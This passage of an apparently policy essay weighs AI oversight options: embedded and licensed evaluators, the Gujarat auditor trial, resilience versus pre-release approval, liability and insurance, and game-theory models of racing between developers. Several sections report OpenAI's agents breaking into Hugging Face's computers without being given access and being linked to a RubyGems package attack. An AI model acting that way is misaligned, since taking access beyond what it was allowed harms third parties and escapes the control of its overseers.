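Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, where they can watch bankers make decisions. The comparison is useful mainly for showing what embedded evaluators lack. Bank examiners are public employees with a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour. Embedded AI evaluators have only the access a company agrees to give them, and the company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

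Even with a legal right of access, evaluators may identify a danger without being able or willing to stop it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review reported that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings about the bank but had not made it fix its problems in time. To have much effect, embedded evaluators would need to report directly to an official who could act on their warnings.

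Banking also shows the risk of letting companies choose their regulators, as they would in Hadfield and Clark's system. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for being less strict. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. This is only one case, and Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before the switch, but it shows how competing for customers can give a regulator less reason to be strict.

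### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

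The experiment covered 473 plants. The economists left about half of them, chosen at random, under the existing system. For the others, they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random sample of about 20% of the pollution readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

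Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors were therefore wrongly reporting roughly half of all plants as within the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below it.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This matters because more honest reports would be of little use if nobody acted on them. The plants probably responded because the regulator could impose serious penalties, including closure, for extreme pollution.

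The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work and pay can affect their honesty. It is weaker evidence for any one remedy, because the economists introduced most of the changes together. Random assignment might have caused most of the improvement, or the rechecks might have been enough without it. AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Many of them entered the field because they worry about AI, and a false report could destroy their reputations. But the industry of profit-seeking evaluators that Hadfield and Clark hope to create would probably attract people with other motives.

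Credit rating agencies failed in a similar way before the financial crisis of 2008. Sellers of complicated mortgage investments paid the agencies for ratings, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark blame the agencies' protection from liability and the lack of formal government oversight. They conclude that private regulators need close supervision and a credible threat of losing their licences.

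### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees and controls their careers.

The 737 MAX's new flight-control software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the software worked. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

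In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work for the FAA, and 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee. Government inspectors had repeatedly criticised the FAA's oversight before the crashes. Hadfield and Clark call that oversight "grossly underfunded and inadequate".

A licensed AI evaluator would be more independent than these employees because the developer could not promote or dismiss its staff. Boeing's case is therefore a stronger argument against leaving checks to the companies than against licensing outsiders. But outsiders might still have missed the deception, since they too depend on what a company tells them. Embedded evaluators are somewhat harder to deceive because they can read documents and talk to engineers themselves, provided the company does not choose which ones.

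The FAA also shows why a government that delegates safety checks still needs its own experts. Someone at the agency has to know enough to notice when a company changes an important system and to ask for a new assessment. This would be harder for an AI agency, because developers can change a model's behaviour far faster than Boeing can redesign an aircraft.

### What the AI laws borrow from Gujarat

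The new state laws contain few of the remedies from the Gujarat trial, and no state law assigns auditors at random. Companies in California choose their own auditors, and according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), developers in Illinois will also hire theirs.

The laws also leave the company to pay its auditor. SB 813 and SB 315 prohibit fees that depend on the result, and under SB 315 the fee must be the auditor's only financial connection with the developer. These rules prevent a company from offering a bonus for a good report but still let it replace a strict auditor the following year. An auditor who expects to be replaced for being strict has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed.

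California's laws don't require rechecks either. The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but nobody has to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. A lenient audit may produce no complaint, because the company is happy with the result and the public has not seen it. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years, so a future law could add rechecks without much difficulty. In Illinois, outsiders will be able to look for suspicious findings in the published reports, though the passages left out of those reports may be the most useful.

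Central payment would be the easiest remedy to add. The state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the evaluators itself. National banks already fund their main federal supervisor in a similar way, without paying individual examiners. The fee would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Random assignment is much harder with few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney, but far fewer people can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon. Many of them have worked for the developers, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did at OpenAI. After excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest or the wrong skills, the state might have nobody left to choose from. Developers would also object to sharing their secrets with a new organisation every year. A regular rotation, perhaps every three years,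 would be a reasonable compromise.

The small number of developers makes dishonesty more tempting too. Suppose an evaluator has *k* customers of equal value and one of them has an unsafe model. If the evaluator reports this honestly, it loses that customer and keeps *k* − 1. If it lies, it keeps all *k* unless the government catches it, in which case it loses its licence and has none. With a probability *p* of getting caught, lying pays if

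(1 − *p*) × *k* > *k* − 1,

which means that *p* is less than 1/*k*. An evaluator with 30 customers has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of detection is above about 3%. If three evaluators share six developers, each has two customers, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50%. Rechecking 20% of the work, as in Gujarat, would be too little even if every recheck revealed the truth. Fines and damage to an evaluator's reputation would improve these odds, and central payment combined with assignment by the state would remove most of the temptation.

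Rechecks would also be less conclusive than they were in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model because they used different prompts or gave it different tools, so a disagreement would not prove that either had lied. A government could still save a copy of the model and repeat the same tests on it. It could also give evaluators a model in which officials had hidden a dangerous ability, and see who found it.

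Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market needs enough companies to support several competing regulators, and that two or three developers would probably be too few. They also hope to make the government's job easier by having it supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only about six leading developers, so the government would have about as many organisations to supervise as before. Revoking an evaluator's licence would also be difficult, because the remaining evaluators might not have enough staff to take on its customers. The government could keep its own testing team, such as CAISI, to step in, but it would then have to recruit many of the same scarce experts.

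## The case against approval before release

Government testing and licensed evaluation work only if someone can examine a model and judge whether it is safe to release. Critics of approval before release doubt that anyone can, because the same model may be harmless when one person uses it and dangerous when another does. They would focus most guardrails on how people use AI and on protecting the hospitals, banks and laboratories that criminals might use it to attack. Most of these critics still want some rules, but they would let companies release models without permission and hold people responsible for what they do with them.

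### Why safety depends on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed this argument in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while remaining under human control.

One of their main examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A criminal might use a model to collect public information about a company's staff, choose targets and write each target a persuasive message. Each task has innocent uses, and only the criminal's own software combines them into an attack. When asked for a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. If the developer trains it to refuse such requests, honest marketers lose a useful tool. The developer could give the model more information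 about each user to help it judge their intentions, but that would put a great deal of private data at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop a phishing email whether a person or an AI wrote it. Suppliers of materials that could be used in biological weapons can screen their customers whether or not those customers used AI.

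A model can also pass its tests and then fail in a new setting. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to warn a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

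This argument is convincing for abilities with many good uses, but weaker for a few specialised ones. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for step-by-step help in making a virus more contagious, so blocking such requests affects few legitimate users. Hacking is a harder case, because a person who asks a model to find a security flaw may want to fix it or exploit it. Fable 5's filters block some ordinary coding work for this reason.

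The phishing example also covers only harm that begins with a malicious user, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to redesign it if it misbehaved. But the agents reached Hugging Face's computers without anyone giving them access. The incident partly supports the case for defences outside the model. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

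### Resilience and limits on who can build

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models.

Narayanan and Kapoor have several objections to nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs let more people use it, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Limits would also leave the world dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one could then affect every product built on it. For example, worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Finally, they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people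 reject, such as forecasts of AI catastrophe.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The export controls on Fable 5 a month later did all three. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June is much milder by these criteria, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a review could give defenders time to prepare.

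They doubt that restrictions can buy much more time than that, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A simple example shows what a few months are worth. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital computers, and criminals will have an equally good open-weight model in three months. The hospitals can start repairs with the new model at once. The number of months in which criminals can exploit the flaws is the repair time minus the hospitals' head start:

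| | Repairs take 12 months | Repairs take 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the new model at once | 12 | 4 |
| Only defenders get it for the first 3 months | 9 | 1 |

In this example, faster repairs help more than the restriction, but the two work best together. This is an argument for limited early releases such as Project Glasswing, provided the defenders include hospitals as well as technology companies.

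Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use AI tools to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for people who report flaws in these systems, so that repairs happen faster. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

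Narayanan and Kapoor find some encouragement in the history of cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. But a fuzzer usually leaves a person to work out how to exploit the flaw, whereas OpenAI concluded in September that Astra could both find flaws and work out how to exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to take down major shopping sites.

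The main practical weakness of resilience is that governments have to fund and organise it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little so far. A resilience programme needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but legislators have to compare approval with the resilience that governments will actually fund, which may be much less than Narayanan and Kapoor want.

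Someone can support resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the inference that because AI's effects arrive gradually, it must resemble earlier technologies. But it accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defensive uses of AI while adversaries improve their attacks would be dangerous.

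### Open-weight models

The argument for resilience also supports publishing models' weights. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. Researchers could examine the model directly without asking its developer for access. The added competition would also reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same few systems.

Defenders of open weights want regulators to consider only marginal risk, which is the extra harm a model makes possible beyond what existing models and the internet already allow. By this standard, publishing a model that is no better than existing ones adds little danger. However, each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten models could each be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and the last could still be far more dangerous than the first.

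Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases more cautiously than their other proposals. They think that most forms of resilience will help whatever happens with AI, but that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course. A government could change course on future models, but it could not retrieve weights companies had already published.

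### Rules for each use

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University call for precise rules about what AI may do in particular settings. They base their proposal on DBOT, a system they built to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same answer if asked twice in a day, but DBOT often doesn't, although about two-thirds of its valuations are within roughly 7% of the average.

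Dhar and Sedoc would trust DBOT much less if that figure were 30%. The same amount of variation might be welcome in a system that designs houses but unacceptable in one that gives mental health advice. They therefore want regulators to decide how much variation to allow in each use. A financial product might have to disclose how much its answers vary, while an AI companion might need to check users' ages and detect when someone is at risk. They take the finance industry as their example, where banks created compliance departments after regulators fined them for mistreating clients.

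Self-driving cars suggest that such rules can work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, the most cautious of the leading companies, has the best safety record and has done well commercially. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. But the example doesn't count against approval in general, because Cruise needed permission to put its cars on public roads. Regulators were approving a use of AI in advance, in a setting where they could define a safe result.

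Social media is a less encouraging example. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find the cause, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. With general-purpose models, harm will be easy to trace in some uses and hard to trace in others.

Rules on use also do little to stop people who intend to break them. A thief will ignore a requirement to disclose the variation in an AI's forecasts, even if banks comply. Dhar and Sedoc's proposal therefore works best for accidents and bad products, which may well be most of the harm that AI does. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, makes a similar distinction, noting that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

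American states already have room to write laws on how AI models are used or deployed. Even the Great American AI Act, the June draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, made an exception for such laws, ArcaMax reported.

### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability rules, a company can release a model without permission but must pay if the model hurts someone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summarises the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Officials do not have to predict the harm, because a court examines it after it happens.

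Under the ordinary law of negligence, a victim generally has to show four things, according to Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*:

1. The company had a duty to take care.
2. It failed to take reasonable precautions.
3. The victim suffered an injury that the law recognises.
4. The company's failure caused the injury.

In a case like the one at Hugging Face, a court would probably focus on whether the developer had isolated its training systems and monitored them properly. It would not matter that the agents acted on their own. Keith reported that the lawyer Aaron Rieke told a panel that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

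Other cases would be harder because several people might have modified an open-weight model before it caused harm, and a court would have to decide whose failure was responsible. The victim might not know whose agent was involved. In May 2026 an attack using hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a service that distributes software, to pause new registrations. Researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents from clues such as "oai" in the packages' names, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating.

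The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would extend the federal law against hacking to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators, the people or businesses that run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

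The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not testing its models for hacking ability. The bill leaves courts to interpret "reasonable safeguards", so developers might wait years for a clear standard. Existing law already covers some reckless hacking and lets victims sue, as Mondaq notes, but it was written for human hackers who choose to break in.

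Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people who never used a developer's product and so never agreed to its terms. Crowell & Moring read both bills as creating new grounds to sue developers and operators over hacking. Trahan released her bill as a draft on 7 October (Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

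A stricter approach, set out in a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models caused, even if the victims could not identify a defect. The bill would exempt start-ups, university researchers and ordinary users. Strict liability would spare courts from deciding which precautions were reasonable and move risk from society to the companies that profit, as Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) puts it. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

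### When the damage is worth more than the company

Liability deters a company too little when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, and it also leaves victims without full compensation. Suppose a company worth $20 billion can release a model now or spend six months improving its safeguards. Releasing it now would earn an extra $500 million but add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion.

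A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion for society. The shareholders can lose only $20 billion, so their expected cost is $200 million, and releasing the model leaves them with an expected gain of $300 million. If the disaster happens, the victims will recover at most 20 cents for each dollar of damage, and a stricter rule would not help them because the company will have nothing left.

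One reason to include criminal penalties is that prison sentences could deter executives whom a fine on the company would not. But criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and speakers on the panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

Compulsory insurance could also help. If the company had to insure against the whole $100 billion, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $1 billion more for the early release, and the company would make more money by waiting. The panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear plants must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the government or the victims would bear the loss.

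Insurers would also struggle to price the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events to learn from, and insurers would have the same problem. If an insurer put the probability at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would charge only $100 million, and the early release would again look profitable.

Some legislators would combine liability with the power to stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This combination is sensible because the power to block would cover the disasters for which liability is too weak.

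### Contracts and insurers

Large customers can demand safeguards without waiting for Congress. A column in the Observer urges banks, hospitals and retailers to agree on common terms for buying AI. A supplier would have to provide independent test results, give access to evidence after an incident and fix any controls that failed. The customer could suspend the system in the meantime.

The column draws a lesson from Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, hid losses of about £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded his trades. The lesson is that an AI agent should not control the only reliable record of what it did, and that someone else should approve its most important actions.

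Insurers can reinforce these demands. Many businesses adopted multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, because insurers refused to cover them without it. Insurers have similarly begun to base policies on AIUC-1, an AI agent standard that JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft helped develop. Independent auditors check whether an agent meets the standard. PACT AI, a group that includes hospitals, retailers and insurers, is promoting independent checks more widely.

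Insurers need to know how often AI agents fail before they can set sensible terms. Since 2002, banks have shared anonymous records of their operational losses through the association ORX, whose database now holds more than a million events. AI companies and their customers have no comparable record, and every company has a reason to underreport its incidents.

Contracts can also weaken safeguards when the supplier has more bargaining power. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a dentist's office probably cannot. Even a strong contract mainly protects the parties that signed it. A bank will pay to stop an agent from stealing its money, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons. No customer's contract would have covered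 the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using them itself.

### Whether approval protects established companies

Critics also suspect that leading AI companies want approval rules to keep competitors out. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that AI firms are losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and want to protect themselves with "barriers which they will define". Hawley likewise objects to letting AI companies write their own regulations.

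The economic argument is that required approval burdens small companies more than large ones, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose approval tests cost $20 million for each model. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $40 million. Delay is also more dangerous for a company with one product than for one with ten. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called one 2025 bill for approval by the Energy Department "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" (Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025)). An official with that veto could also use it against companies the government dislikes.

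Anthropic answers that its proposals apply only to the most powerful models, including its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, which would require tests, independent evaluation and strong security. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, but only with a judge's approval. Most start-ups would never build a model large enough for these rules to apply.

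This is a good answer for small companies that build products with existing models. It is less convincing for a company that wants to compete directly with Anthropic, because that company would face the full cost as soon as it came close. It also does not remove the suspicion about who wrote the rules. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder to block any company's models, including Anthropic's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

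Liability can protect established companies too. A large company can afford years of lawsuits, while a single lawsuit might bankrupt a start-up. Compulsory insurance against a $100 billion disaster would be a far greater barrier to new entrants than a $20 million test. The fairest way to reduce this advantage is for the government to pay for tests on new entrants' models, or to charge developers in proportion to their revenue.

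### If one release could do permanent harm

Much of the case against approval relies on courts, insurers and regulators of how AI is used, all of which respond to harm after it has happened. That part of the case fails if a single release could help someone start a pandemic that killed millions. This possibility weakens the argument for open weights most, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

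Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to uncertain forecasts is also weaker in this case. If nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, nobody can be confident that it is low. Their principle that the state should not restrict freedom based on disputed beliefs has force, but the people who might die in a pandemic have not agreed to the risk.

Their case for resilience still holds, since screening DNA orders and developing vaccines quickly would help against a dangerous virus whether its maker used an American model, a foreign one or none at all. Their doubts about enforcement also hold, because an American agency cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model a few months later. Approval would also come too late for harm that a model does before release.

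These points favour requiring approval only for models that could help cause permanent, large-scale harm. Even this rule might delay the danger by only a few months. A government that held back a model with dangerous biological abilities would need to use those months to improve screening and vaccines, or people would be almost as vulnerable when the next such model appeared.

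## How racing affects safety, between companies and between countries

A company that holds a model back for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows its own companies may fall behind a rival. "Race dynamics" is the usual name for this pressure to skimp on safety for fear that someone else will get ahead. People use it to argue for opposite policies. Supporters of a common rule say that a company that is careful alone will fall behind, while opponents say that American rules would mainly help China.

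### A model of a race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to calculate how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
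3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

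The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The rival can win only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ, so the most it can gain by winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). The rival will therefore stay out of the way as long as

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, because the rival has less to gain from a gamble.

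Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what each team knows. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

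These numbers illustrate a pattern and are not forecasts. Less enmity between teams always makes a disaster less likely. More teams usually make one more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning unless it takes risks. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

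Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in the model. A team that knows nothing about its position takes moderate risks, but one that sees a rival close behind may give up nearly all its precautions. Outside evaluators who work at several companies could therefore do harm if they revealed how close the companies were to each other. However, the model leaves out uncertainty about whether a rival is keeping its safety promises, which evaluators could reduce. They should report on safeguards and be careful about what they reveal about a company's progress.

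Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a related promise from OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if it came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified, so the promise may never take effect.

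### What a minimum standard would change

The paper by Armstrong and colleagues does not consider a legal minimum for safety. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, adds one to the model. It keeps the two teams, the public information and the lead of 0.2, and requires safety to be at least 0.5.

If the rule applies to both teams, the rival cannot choose safety below 0.5, so the leader can choose safety of up to 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2) and still win. If the rule applies only to the leader, the rival can win with safety just under 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2). It will choose to win at either level of enmity, because winning gives it about 0.3, while letting the leader win gives it nothing at enmity 1 and 0.25 at enmity 0.5.

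| Who must meet the minimum of 0.5 | Winner's safety at enmity 1 | Winner's safety at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 (leader wins) | 0.4 (leader wins) |
| Both teams | 0.7 (leader wins) | 0.7 (leader wins) |
| The leader alone | 0.3 (rival wins) | 0.3 (rival wins) |

A common safety minimum makes the race much safer in both cases. At enmity 0.5, it also benefits both teams because a disaster is less likely. The leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.35. At enmity 1, the rival gets nothing with or without the rule, so it has no reason to agree to it.

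A minimum safety level for the leader alone improves safety at enmity 1, where the leader would otherwise have taken enormous risks, but reduces it at enmity 0.5. In both cases the leader loses the race, so it will resist the rule even when the rule would make the world safer. A weak rule can be worse than a strict one. At enmity 1, a minimum of 0.3 for the leader alone would let the rival win with safety of 0.1, half the level without any rule.

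A larger lead changes this result. At enmity 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.25 would choose safety of 0.5 anyway, so the rule would not change its behavior. Whether one-sided regulation helps the rival therefore depends on the size of the lead, and a country that is far enough ahead can be careful on its own without helping its rival.

### When better safety methods make a race more dangerous

In this model, a developer cannot delay building AI until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines races between two countries that can wait. Each country can deploy a technology right away or first learn how to minimise its risks, and a disaster would harm both countries.

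One of its findings is that safety research can speed up the race. Suppose a country's most powerful weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The country thinks this is too dangerous and uses an older version with a 5% risk. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 15%, and the country decides to deploy it. The research succeeded, but the risk of disaster has tripled from 5% to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

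Risk compensation does not always cancel the whole benefit of safety research. If researchers had reduced the risk to 3%, the country would have been safer despite deploying the more powerful weapon. If it had already been using the powerful version at 30%, any reduction in risk would have made it safer. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when developers are holding back a technology and the research makes it just safe enough for them to deploy. A filter that blocks most dangerous requests could have this effect if it led a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept private.

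The two models give different results for close races. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with public information take more risks as the gap between them shrinks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and become more careful once it catches up. If the countries are less hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, the one behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up. An effort to increase the American lead could therefore make China more cautious or more reckless, depending on how far behind it is and how much it fears losing.

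Both models leave out a great deal. They describe a race with a single winner, but AI companies compete for customers year after year, and the second-place company can earn billions of dollars. Some precautions also help companies sell their products, since businesses don't want AI agents that delete their files. In the earlier model, teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas OpenAI did not foresee its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Neither model includes courts, insurers or an agency that could punish a reckless winner. The models are useful for showing how incentives can interact, but legislators cannot use them to measure how dangerous the present race is.

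### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

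In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses this difference and endorses the request. One such tool might let outsiders check how much computing power a company is using to train a model. Without such a check, a company that agreed to slow down could not tell whether its competitors had done the same.

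The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down.

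A small change in these payoffs would make the problem much easier. If racing alone were worth only 2, perhaps because the company feared an accident, each company would prefer to slow down once it was sure the other would too. An agreement to slow down would then need a reliable way for the companies to check on each other, but no penalties. With the original payoffs, checking would not be enough, because each company would still gain by breaking the agreement.

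Some executives' statements fit the easier version. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company saying it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Axios reports that Altman said after the July incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. But a company gives up nothing by saying this while nobody can verify a slowdown. A law with penalties would work in either version, which is a good reason not to rely on verification alone.

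### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 12 September 2026. He had once thought a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By the summer of 2026, he had changed his mind for two reasons.

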